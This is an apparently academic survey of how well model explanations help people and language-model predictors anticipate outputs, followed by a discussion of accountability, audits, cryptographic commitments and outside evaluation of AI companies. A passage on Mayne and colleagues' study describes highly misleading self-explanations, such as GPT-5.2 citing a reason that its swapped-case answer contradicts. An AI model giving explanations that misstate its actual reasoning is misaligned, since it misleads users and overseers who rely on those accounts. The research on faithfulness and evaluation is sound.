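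Participants saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. They guessed how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote down their reasoning. In the second phase they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, either the reasoning it wrote before answering or a justification it gave afterwards. The study used 50 original questions, each with seven follow-ups. For each question, language models wrote three of the follow-ups freely, and the other four changed the original question in particular ways.

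| Follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adds background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a word such as "all" or "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Supposes that a fact were different | 36% | 40% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

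The explanations raised people's accuracy by only two points overall, while increasing their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38. Hong and Roth conclude that such explanations can help people understand a model's behaviour, but their results with people only weakly support this. They evaluated 100 questions of each type, so even the largest gain comes from no more than about six answers, and they give no margin of error.

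The study meets three of Hase and Bansal's four controls. It has a baseline, tests people on different questions from the ones it explains, and requires them to answer, but it doesn't balance the items. In the larger set of questions the researchers drew from, the model's answer changed on only 35% of the follow-ups that added background facts, so a participant who always repeated the model's first answer would be right about 65% of the time.

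The participants' written reasons help explain the mixed results. People did well when the explanation stated a principle they could apply to the follow-up. They learned little when the follow-up was nearly the same as the original, since they usually got it right anyway. Sometimes a persuasive detail misled them. One explanation compared the work of mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded from this that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, replacing a correct prediction with a wrong one.

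Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1. Averaged over all the models being explained, explanations raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by about 31 points and GPT-4.1's by about 15. These gains are much larger than the two points for people, but the tests had different rules. The language models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, and explanations mainly made them guess more often. When GPT-3.5 Turbo did guess about GPT-4, explanations changed its accuracy by between −3 and +7 points, depending on the type of follow-up and explanation, which is much closer to the result for people.

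The judges were also poor stand-ins for individual people. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same answer as the participants 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them, where chance agreement would be 50%. The stronger judge did no better, averaging about 57% in both phases. Hong and Roth's later paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), uses only language models as predictors and leaves open how closely such results match human prediction.

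These questions all have short answers, so predictions are easy to mark. When a model writes a summary or gives advice, nobody can list every acceptable output in advance. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) therefore treats a person's prediction as a set. The prediction is correct if the model's actual output for a new input, M(x′), belongs to h(x′), the set of outputs the person would expect for that input. The explanation must also narrow this set, because otherwise any output would count as a success. An explanation that a summary "should include the key event" applies to many articles, while one that mentions only the opening of the Paris Olympics applies to very few.

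### Does a more faithful explanation help people predict?

Developers who try to improve an explanation's fidelity usually assume that people will benefit. Colin and co-authors had found no clear link between fidelity and benefit in experiments with real explanations of image classifiers, but those explanations also differed in appearance and complexity. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied only the fidelity in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* They showed 200 people wavy lines and asked which of two classes an imaginary AI would choose for each. The AI chose class A if one short stretch of the line contained a peak, and class B if it contained a valley. A coloured band, like those that real explanation methods produce, marked the stretch that supposedly mattered.

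The band covered exactly the right stretch for one group, and the researchers shifted it for the others so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it did. Participants practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's choice after each prediction, then predicted 20 more without feedback. They could see the band during the test, but they still had to see whether it marked a peak or a valley to know the answer. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

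| Share of the band in the right place | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Fidelity clearly affected how well people predicted the model, but not at every step. They did worse at 70% fidelity than at 85%, but a further drop to 55% made no meaningful difference, perhaps because accuracy was already close to chance. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Developers therefore can't assume that a small improvement in measured fidelity will help users predict the model. Even with perfect explanations, many participants stayed near chance while others did very well, so few scored near the 69% average.

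This experiment also lacked a group without explanations, so it can't show whether the badly placed bands were useless or misleading. People in the worst two groups often didn't notice that they had learned little. At 55% fidelity, 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those given perfect explanations.

In the main experiment of *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 340 people to predict how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms. The labels were "Type 1" and "Type 2", so people could not rely on what they knew about wine or mushrooms. Participants learned from a decision tree, a list of weights or a mixture of the two, and the explanation was visible on some trials but hidden on others.

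People given the decision tree were right more often when they could see it than when it was hidden (78.7% against 63.9% for mushrooms, and 74.8% against 63.9% for wines). Hiding the weights made no significant difference. The choice between the two explanations therefore depends partly on whether people will be able to look at them. With the explanations hidden, people given the weights were more accurate for wines than people given the tree (72.3% against 63.9%). With the explanations visible, people given the tree were more accurate for mushrooms (78.7% against 65.6%).

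Memory may also have affected Hase and Bansal's results. Their forward test removed the explanations before people made predictions, and some participants said they struggled to remember what they had learned. The counterfactual test kept the explanations in view. Hase and Bansal suggest this could be why prototypes seemed to help only in the counterfactual test.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues used the older form of counterfactual test, in which people change one attribute to make the model give the other output. For wines, 43.6% of attempts succeeded with weights and 26.8% with the tree. The researchers conclude that counterfactual tasks are harder than forward ones, but the raw percentages don't establish this, because a random guess is right half the time in the forward test and a random edit needn't succeed as often. The explanations also matched the network on only 90% of cases. So someone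 could read the tree perfectly, move a wine just past its threshold and still fail because the network's threshold was elsewhere. In the researchers' simulations, larger edits succeeded more often, which fits this explanation.

### Right for the wrong reason

A correct prediction does not show that someone has understood the model. Suppose the applicant who was told "short credit history" concludes that the lender refuses everyone with a short history and approves everyone else. The lender actually refuses applicants with a short history only if they have at least one other mark, but the applicant's rule still gives the right decision on seven of the eight rows of the table. The reader got all three changes in the counterfactual test right for the same reason. A rule that refuses all applicants with late payments and no one else is right on five rows, no better than always answering "approve".

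In the experiment with wavy lines, Baer and colleagues asked people to describe the pattern that the AI used. Of the 51 people with perfect explanations, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 test items correctly. Only 12 of these 23 described the true rule, while nine described a wrong one and two gave no pattern. Some may have learned to recognise the right shape without being able to put it into words, since abstract curves are hard to describe. Even so, prediction scores alone would have put all 23 in the same group.

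Asking people to think aloud can reveal faulty methods that can't be seen in their scores. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) listened to 20 students as they predicted how a model would classify wines and other items from five attributes. Some students were shown how important each attribute had been to the output, but not which output it favoured. One of them decided that the answer was type 1 whenever "Vinegar Taint" was more important than alcohol. A rule like this can work for a run of similar cases, but it ignores how much of each the wine contains, which the model uses to classify it.

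An explanation can also help people predict a model's answers by teaching them about the task. If a language model's reasoning includes the facts needed to answer a question, a reader can work out the correct answer and guess that the model will reach it too. This improves predictions only when the model is right, which is one more reason to include questions it gets wrong in the test.

How much a wrong reason matters depends on what the person needs to do. An applicant who wants to know whether clearing the late payments will be enough can manage with the false rule about credit history. But a debt adviser who used the rule with many clients would discourage those with a short history and no other marks from applying, although the model would return 0.2 for them and the lender would approve their loans. Experimenters can catch this error by including such a client among the test cases, but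 only if they know the model well enough to realise the case is needed.

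## Simulatability tested with language models

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so they are usually small and their results uncertain, as in Hase and Bansal's study. Language models can take the same kind of test thousands of times. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ran 24,560 experimental settings through GPT-4o-mini for about $7. At that price, researchers can compare many explanation methods, models and datasets under the same conditions.

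Replacing the human reader with a language model changes what the test measures. A language model may know more about the task than a person does, and it doesn't have to remember the examples because they stay in its prompt. It may also extract information that no person could. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, point out that a model's raw weights describe it perfectly but do not help a person predict its outputs. A computer with the same weights could predict every output by running the model. A high score from a machine predictor is therefore evidence that an explanation contains usable information, but not that people can use it.

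### From trained students to prompted readers

Early versions of the test used a trained "student" model in place of a human reader. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, trained T5, a small language model, to predict another model's answer from a question and an explanation. During training they randomly left out the question or the explanation, so that the same student could also predict the answer from either one alone.

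This let them check whether an explanation simply gave the answer away. A letter that begins "We refused your application because" tells the reader the decision before it gives any reason. Hase and colleagues counted an explanation as leaking if the student could recover the answer from it without seeing the question. Explanations written by people leaked about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in the other. The researchers therefore calculated the effect separately for the two groups and gave each group equal weight:

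leakage-adjusted simulatability = ½ (G₁ + G₀)

G₁ is the student's accuracy with explanations minus its accuracy without them on examples where the explanation leaks the answer, and G₀ is the same difference on the other examples.

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, trained separate student models with and without explanations and compared their scores. They also measured the explanations' fidelity, complexity and agreement with human annotations. Different types of explanation did best on different measures. Explanations linking pairs of phrases helped the students most, while those highlighting single words had the best comprehensiveness.

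A student model trained on thousands of examples may pick up patterns that a person would never notice, such as explanations that tend to highlight punctuation before a particular answer. A large language model can read an explanation as ordinary text without such training, which is closer to what a person does.

Chen and colleagues built their test around this kind of reading. A model answers a question and explains its answer, and other language models write follow-up questions related to the explanation. A predictor then works out what the explanation implies about each follow-up. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, it should also say that penguins can fly. The predictor sets aside any follow-up that the explanation doesn't settle. The test gives two scores:

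precision = share of the remaining follow-ups on which the prediction matches the model's answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between those follow-ups

When people used explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to predict the models' answers to yes-or-no questions, the explanations had a precision of 77% to 84%. Precision was almost uncorrelated with how plausible people found the explanations (0.012), so training a model to write explanations that people like may not make it more predictable.

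Chen and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 could replace the human predictors. They used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On the yes-or-no questions, GPT-4's agreement with people was 0.49, and people's agreement with one another was 0.50. On a second task, predicting which of two replies a model would prefer, the figures were 0.30 and 0.27. People agreed so little with one another on the second task that matching them was not hard. The human predictors had passed an exam and were following a rule about what counts as an implication. Hong and Roth instead asked volunteers for their own guesses, which language models matched only slightly more often than chance. GPT-4 may therefore be a fair substitute for trained annotators but a poor one for ordinary readers.

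*ConSim* returned to forward simulation. It tests explanations that describe a text classifier through *concepts*, patterns in the network's internal activity that a program labels with typical words. The predictor reads a description of the task, usually with a list of the concepts that matter for each class. In most versions it then studies examples of the classifier's outputs. Finally, it predicts the classifier's outputs for new texts, which come without explanations. Poché and colleagues chose the texts so that the classifier was wrong about half of them.

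GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini models ranked the methods for finding concepts in nearly the same order, but Poché and colleagues acknowledge that there is no proof people would rank them the same way. Explanations made no detectable difference when GPT-4o-mini could see the real class names. It seemed to be classifying the texts itself and ignoring the concepts. When the researchers replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0", the explanations clearly helped.

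### How much of the possible gain

Chen and colleagues' test has no baseline without explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added one. Their predictor sees a question, a model's answer and an altered question. It predicts the model's answer to the altered question twice, without the model's explanation and with it. They define

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

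The numerator is the change in accuracy, the same effect that Hase and Bansal measured with people, and the denominator is the largest improvement possible. If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the improvement is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so the gain is 0.3. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 gives the same gain. A gain of 1 means every prediction was correct with the explanation, 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative number means it lowered accuracy. When accuracy without the explanation is already close to 1, the denominator is so small that a few lucky guesses can change the result a lot.

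Mayne and colleagues wanted a test of faithfulness that would still work on capable models. Many older tests put a misleading hint in the question and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Newer models fall for such hints less often, so these tests have little to measure.

The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Most questions described a person in a few sentences and asked, for example, whether the person had heart disease, earned more than $50,000 or would soon leave a job. The seventh dataset consisted of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. The researchers used five language models as predictors and averaged their results. The table gives the figures for five of the 18 models.

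| Model explaining itself | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. Gains increased with model size in the Qwen 3 family, but not among the commercial models. For the Qwen 3 models, the explanations written for users, which averaged 135 words, helped the predictors more than the raw reasoning, which averaged 722.

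The last column covers explanations that Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, about 5% to 15% of the total. In one dilemma, the car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve.

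That explanation is misleading, but the 5% to 15% figure probably overstates the problem. The researchers counted every case in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation, which can include cases they would have got wrong without it. Some results were also much worse than the averages. Across all the models, the gain was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset but only 6.0% on the car dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions worse (−30.4%).

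Some of the errors occur because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. A predictor that knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer to every question would have achieved a gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for predictions based on the model's explanations. Inconsistent answers therefore account for less than half of the shortfall.

A sensible explanation of heart disease might help a predictor regardless of which model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced larger gains in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with those from other families.

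The researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage of a model's own explanations is consistent but small, since explanations from outside models achieved roughly nine-tenths of the gain. This advantage also need not come from a model observing its own workings. A model may state a belief about heart disease and then apply it to the next patient, so its explanation would help a predictor even if the model had no insight into how it reached its first answer.

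### Which altered cases to test

As in tests with people, the result depends on which altered questions the researchers choose. When the lender's applicant with all three marks loses one mark at a time, the letter citing a short credit history leads to three correct predictions, and the letter citing late payments leads to one. Always predicting another refusal, without any letter, gives two correct predictions.

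| Changes tested | Accuracy without a letter | Gain from "late payments" | Gain from "short credit history" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mark removed | 2 of 3 | −1 | 1 |
| One or two marks removed | 2 of 6 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

When the test also includes applicants with two marks removed, the letter citing late payments goes from harmful to mildly helpful, even though the letter and the lender's model are unchanged.

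Mayne and colleagues criticise three ways of choosing altered questions. Some researchers change one feature at a time, which can't show whether an explanation captures how features interact. Others insert random words or let a language model edit the question freely, which can produce cases that make no sense. When Mayne and colleagues applied an earlier method to their own data, it produced a case of a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause after 40.

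A follow-up question can also differ too much from the original. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from Chen and colleagues' paper, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. The follow-up asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Predicting the answer requires knowing how much the model believes a dollar bill weighs, which the explanation doesn't mention.

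To avoid these problems, Mayne and colleagues took their altered questions from the datasets themselves. For most datasets, they looked for records that differed from the original in no more than two features, and chose records with a mix of correct answers. The cases are therefore realistic, though the method works most easily with data in tables. In a separate test with Qwen 3 32B, the gain fell as the researchers allowed more features to differ, as expected, since an explanation of one case should be less informative about a very different one. Gains from two studies are therefore comparable only if their altered questions differ from the originals by similar amounts.

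The most useful follow-up questions may differ between predictors. Hong and Roth's weaker predictor, GPT-3.5 Turbo, usually gained most from explanations when the follow-up replaced a key term. For the stronger one, GPT-4.1, changes to words such as "all" and "some" were among the most useful. Explanations had less room to help GPT-4.1 when the follow-up added background facts, because it already predicted 62.7% of those answers correctly without an explanation, compared with 40.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

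### Two shortcuts

A predictor can also do well by solving the task itself. For example, someone who knew only that a lender approves or refuses applicants with up to three marks against them might guess that it refuses anyone with two or more. This guess is right for seven of the eight rows in the lender's table. Even a perfect explanation of the model could then correct only one row, the applicant with late payments and high debt.

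In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), Poché and a partly different team looked for this problem by repeating the *ConSim* experiments with new datasets and four other predictors. They also added two kinds of explanation, scores for the importance of each word and reasons written by a language model.

In one version, the predictors saw only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's outputs. They still matched the classifier more than 70% of the time on several datasets. The researchers had again chosen texts so that the classifier got half of them wrong, so a predictor that always gave the correct answer would have matched it only 50% of the time. To reach 70%, a predictor had to make the same mistake as the classifier on at least 40% of the texts the classifier got wrong. Balancing right and wrong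 outputs, which Hase and Bansal recommended for tests with people, is therefore not enough when the predictor and the classifier tend to make the same mistakes.

Explanations had little effect on the predictors' accuracy. For three of the four predictors, concepts generally raised accuracy by one to three percentage points, and the other kinds of explanation helped less. The fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse with explanations. Very different explanations could get the same score. In a test with biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, two methods both averaged 0.712, although one associated dentists with "teeth" and "dentistry" and the other offered only academic words such as "professor", as evidence against the class.

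A dataset of film reviews provides the clearest evidence that predictors were doing the task themselves. Given only the task description and class names, all four predictors identified the correct sentiment in more than 90% of reviews but matched the classifier on only about half. Explicitly telling predictors to imitate the classifier, even when they disagreed with it, generally lowered their scores.

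The researchers call this a hypothesis. The small gains could also mean that the explanations contained little useful information, and similar predictions do not prove that a predictor ignored the explanations. Explanations helped most on a dataset with easily confused classes, such as anger and annoyance. This fits the hypothesis, since a predictor that struggles with the task has more to gain from using the explanation.

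*ConSim* addressed this by hiding the class names, but that creates another shortcut. Suppose experimenters call the lender's decisions "Class 0" and "Class 1". An explanation that revealed only that Class 0 meant refusal would let a predictor use its general knowledge of lending. The predictor's score would rise, although it had learned nothing about how this lender treats a short credit history.

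To test for this, the researchers created a baseline in which the only concept for each class was its real name. When the predictor could already see the names, this baseline scored almost the same as no explanation, as it should. When the names were hidden, it beat every real method, with an average lead of 0.022 over the best of them and 0.138 over no explanation. Removing the class names from explanations would not fully solve the problem, because the predictor could also identify the classes from words such as "teeth" and "dentistry".

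The paper recommends several controls:

- Include many cases that the explained model gets wrong.
- Add a baseline that only reveals the hidden names, and require real explanations to beat it.
- Use several predictors, preferably strong ones, and report the results for each.
- Repeat the test enough times for stable estimates, and report the size of each effect as well as its statistical significance.
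- Choose new or difficult tasks that a predictor can't solve from what it already knows.

The predictors in this study had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before they answered, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models. Those models should be better at following an instruction to imitate a classifier, but they are also better at the classification itself, which may make them more likely to classify the input themselves instead of imitating the classifier.

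### What a baseline can correct

The normalized gain avoids part of the first problem because it doesn't count the accuracy a predictor achieves from general knowledge without the explanation. Assuming a baseline of around 65%, the concepts in the September study would have had a normalized gain of only about 3% to 9%.

Mayne and colleagues avoid the problem of hidden names by leaving the names of the possible answers visible. Their predictor also knows the model's original answer in both versions of the test, so repeating that answer in an explanation doesn't help the predictor.

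But subtraction cannot remove general knowledge contained in the explanation itself. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. In that study, language models explained classifiers trained on well-known data about diabetes, loans and reoffending. A model with no tools for examining the classifiers wrote explanations that scored 0.74 for faithfulness, where chance was 0.5, and this was higher than the score of every method that used such tools.

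Kim and colleagues then removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the classifiers. On the reoffending data, the score of the model without tools fell from 0.78 to 0.54, close to chance. Its average over the three datasets fell to 0.68 according to the paper's text, or 0.60 according to its results table. Their own method, which checks each claim by running the classifier on altered inputs, went from 0.70 to 0.71. Without tools, the model had described what usually predicts diabetes or reoffending, which happened to fit the original classifiers.

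Mayne and colleagues used the same diabetes data and other familiar datasets, where a good general account of the task should help prediction no matter which model wrote it. Their experiment with explanations from other models is therefore the most informative part of the study. A model's own explanations had an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points, which is the part of the gain that depends on a model explaining itself. Some of the remaining gain may still come from faithful explanations, because two models can give the same answer for the same reason.

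The gain also depends on what the predictor knows without the explanation. For the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues tried a second baseline in which the predictor didn't see the original question or answer. Qwen 3 0.6B, which had the smallest gain in the main study, had the largest with this baseline. The model gave almost the same answer to every question, so a predictor could learn a lot from seeing one answer and little more from the explanation.

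Without explanations, the predictors were biased towards predicting that a changed question would change the model's answer. They wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of the cases where the model kept its answer, depending on the predictor. Explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. Part of the gain from explanations may therefore come from correcting a bias that people might not share.

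The gain also depends on the predictor, even when it is divided by the possible improvement. The study's published accuracies imply a gain of about 33% to 36% for the three weaker predictors and 23% or 24% for the two stronger ones. The comparison is rough because the stronger two made predictions for fewer pairs. The predictors largely agreed on which models' explanations helped most, so the ranking of models is more reliable than the size of any one gain.

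Mayne and colleagues' study uses some of the controls in the September paper. It has several predictors, reports margins of error and balances the correct answers to its altered questions. But it doesn't deliberately include many of the models' mistakes, most of its tasks are familiar, and it has no human predictors. In Hong and Roth's experiment, explanations helped language models much more than they helped people, though the two groups followed different rules. To find out how far the gain applies to people, researchers could give them a sample of the 7,000 pairs, with and without the explanations, under the same rules as the language models.

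## Accountability and what it requires

Someone who can predict all of the lender's decisions may still have no way to challenge one. A challenge needs a person who has to respond to it, which is why the standard analysis of accountability comes from political science. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens identifies three stages in the relation between an actor and the forum it answers to: information, questioning and judgment. For Bovens, the possibility of sanctions distinguishes being held to account from merely supplying information.

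### Who answers, to whom and for what

A claim that someone is accountable is incomplete unless it specifies every part of this relation. For the invented lender, the parts might be as follows.

| Part | In the loan example |
|---|---|
| Who answers | The lender, and the person in it who approved the model |
| To whom | The applicant, a regulator or a court |
| For what | One refusal, or the choice of data, scores and threshold |
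| By what standard | The lender's own policy, or the law on credit |
| With what consequences | A reversed decision, compensation or a fine |

Publishing the eight-row table of scores would settle almost none of this. Readers would see that the lender refuses anyone above 0.55, but not who chose that threshold or why. If the threshold were 0.65, the lender would approve an applicant with late payments and a short history. If it were 0.45, the lender would refuse one with late payments and high debt. Whoever chose 0.55 weighed the risk of bad loans against the harm of turning people away, and needs to justify that choice.

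A refused applicant also could not learn from the table who can overturn a refusal. For example, the model does not use the newly arrived immigrant's record of careful borrowing abroad. If a loan officer could count that record, only the debt would count against the applicant, the score would be 0.3 and the lender would approve the loan, but perhaps no one at the lender has the authority to do this.

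A model cannot take the actor's place, because nobody can fine it, dismiss it or make it compensate an applicant. If it writes a justification for refusing a loan, the lender must still answer for that justification. But it may be hard to say which people should be held accountable. An outside firm might fit the scores, a risk committee set the threshold and a loan officer sign the letter, and each could blame the others. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* calls this the problem of many hands. It is one of four barriers to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified in 1996, along with treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without liability for the harm it does. A more readable model would remove none of these barriers, though it would make blaming the computer less convincing.

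### Five sources of evidence

A forum needs evidence before it can judge, and Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021) survey ways to get it in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*. They define accountability more narrowly than Bovens, as the ability to determine whether an AI system behaves as promised, which they regard as necessary for deciding who is to blame. Their methods don't create a forum, so they are best read as ways to inform an existing one.

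The first method is openness about data, process and software. If a lender discloses that its records cover only people who grew up in the country, a regulator can guess that the model will treat immigrants badly, but can't confirm it from the disclosure alone. Similarly, in Kim and Doshi-Velez's example, a self-driving car's lane-following program trained in sunny places may or may not work in snow. Releasing the code lets outsiders run the system and test it, but can expose trade secrets.

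A lender could instead build an interpretable model, which needs no separate explanation. Some researchers consider this the most ethical approach to high-stakes decisions. However, interpretable models are less accurate in some fields, such as image recognition, and a company with years of accumulated code may not be able to start again. Publishing such a model can also reveal trade secrets.

Inspecting a finished model's outputs often doesn't require seeing inside it, so this method suits an outside agency with limited access. It can also reveal flaws that nobody was looking for, but inspectors may see what they expect to see. Kim and Doshi-Velez describe work by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, who found that many saliency methods produced similar maps for a trained network and for one that made random predictions. Researchers had missed this partly because the maps looked right.

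Performance testing requires no understanding of the model. Testers measure how often the system fails before release and keep measuring afterwards. A regulator could combine thousands of loan decisions and find disparities too small to notice in a single file. Monitoring can establish that there is a problem, whereas a description of the data suggests where there might be one. But people have to agree in advance on what to measure and then pay staff to measure it for years. Monitoring also won't reveal why errors occur, and it can miss a badly served group that nobody thought to record.

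The last method is to build in a guarantee. Some models are designed so that a higher income never lowers a credit score. Similarly, in the invented lender's model, adding a mark never lowers the refusal score, and an auditor could confirm this with 12 comparisons in the table. For a large model, designers have to impose the property during training, which may reduce accuracy. Many guarantees no longer hold when their assumptions are false. A guarantee also covers only what it states, so a model that refused everyone would satisfy this one.

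All five methods assume that a standard already exists. Kim and Doshi-Velez think the public and its representatives, not technologists, should decide what counts as fair or safe. Carmakers and airlines already have safety guidelines and tests to meet, but society has not yet worked out how to quantify equal treatment in hiring.

### Checking a rule without seeing it

Under several of these methods, a system cannot be both checked and kept secret. *Accountable Algorithms* (Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey, Solon Barocas and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to do both. It aims for *procedural regularity*, meaning that an organisation fixes its rule in advance and applies the same rule to everyone.

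Before taking any applications, the lender computes and publishes

c = commit(f, k)

where f is its decision rule and k is a secret random key. The string c is a *cryptographic commitment*, which works like a sealed envelope. Outsiders can't work out f from c, and the lender can't later find a different rule that fits the same c. When an applicant with marks x gets decision y, the lender also supplies a *zero-knowledge proof*, a piece of mathematics that convinces a checker that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. The statement here is that the lender knows some f and k for which

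commit(f, k) = c and f(x) = y

Suppose the lender has committed to its table and the threshold of 0.55. An applicant with late payments and high debt scores 0.5 and should get the loan. A manager who wanted to refuse this applicant, or who secretly used 0.45 for certain neighbourhoods, could not produce a valid proof of the refusal. The applicant would learn that the lender had broken its own rule without seeing the table.

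The same tools help with lotteries, such as the one for some American visas. Publishing the software for a random draw doesn't show that the draw was honest, because an official could rerun it until a favoured name came up. If officials commit to the source of randomness beforehand, anyone can check that they used it. Kroll and colleagues conclude that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair.

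Their method proves that the lender followed its rule, but not that the rule is just. The proof also takes the applicant's marks as given, so the immigrant's refusal would come with a valid proof. The lender could address the first problem by proving further facts about the rule, such as that it never uses race, or by showing the rule to a court or regulator in confidence. Catching wrong marks requires somebody to look at the file. A model this small is also hard to keep secret, since eight applicants with different marks could reconstruct every decision by comparing their letters.

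### Whether accountability needs interpretability

Understanding a model may seem unnecessary if a regulator can test its outcomes and check a secret rule. *Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri, 2021) summarises a general argument of this kind by Maya Krishnan. The argument begins by noting that the demand for interpretability is vague. An interpretable system is supposed to be understandable, but people disagree about whether they need to understand the prediction, the workings behind it or the justification for it.

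Krishnan then separates causes from justifications. If you ask someone why they gave an answer and they describe how their neurons are firing, they have given a cause but not a justification. The same is true of an account of the pathways in a neural network. Finally, Krishnan argues that people want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as fairness or trustworthiness. There may be other ways to achieve those ends, so requiring interpretability confuses one possible solution with the problem. A regulator worried about discrimination could compare the lender's refusal rates for different groups without examining the model's internals. Krishnan doesn't claim that this is a decisive case for giving up the concept of interpretability.

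The best reply is that testing outcomes can miss errors nobody anticipated, because a regulator must first decide which outcomes to count. A count of outcomes would have missed the asthma error in the pneumonia model, which researchers found by inspecting the model itself. Kim and Doshi-Velez likewise credit inspection with finding "unknown unknowns" and list the need to choose measures in advance as a limit of monitoring.

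A second reply is that equal refusal rates don't show whether the lender was right to refuse a particular applicant. Krishnan could answer that this applicant needs a justification, such as evidence that people with the same marks often fail to repay, rather than a causal explanation. But Bovens's definition requires the lender to explain its own conduct. Citing the repayment evidence afterwards is a rationalisation if it played no part in the decision, and only someone who knows how the model reached its output can tell whether it did.

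Krishnan's argument is therefore a good one against requiring interpretability in every case. It is weaker where failures are hard to list beforehand or where an individual is owed the actual reasons for a decision. In those cases some people need to understand the model, though they might be auditors rather than the public.

### Records that allow a later check

An auditor who examines a loan refusal a year later depends on the records the lender kept. Mittelstadt calls this kind of record-keeping *traceability* and distinguishes it from interpretability and disclosure. Unless a system records the right data as it runs, nobody can compute an explanation of its output afterwards.

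An auditor can test traceability by drawing past decisions at random and trying to reproduce them. Suppose the auditor picks a refusal from last March. The file shows late payments and high debt, which score 0.5 in today's table, so the applicant should have been approved. The lender may have used a different threshold in March, refitted the scores since, or wrongly marked the credit history as short. A loan officer may also have overruled the model. To find out which happened, the auditor needs the inputs, the version of the model, the threshold in force and the name of anyone who intervened. A simple measure of traceability is the share of sampled decisions that the auditor can reproduce or trace to a named person's override.

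Reproducing a decision establishes what happened, though not whether the decision was good. The lender then can't answer a complaint with an account that nobody can check.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Auditors also need access and the freedom to report what they find. AI companies began to negotiate both in public in 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic wrote that it wanted to be "publicly accountable" for its decisions but could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. It said it would instead give outside evaluators deep access and have them publish their evidence and conclusions. The main evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models.

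*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), an article on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, describes the terms on which Anthropic is giving independent researchers employee-level access. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data or details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

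METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, which is broader than the categories announced in October. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR disclosed this and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

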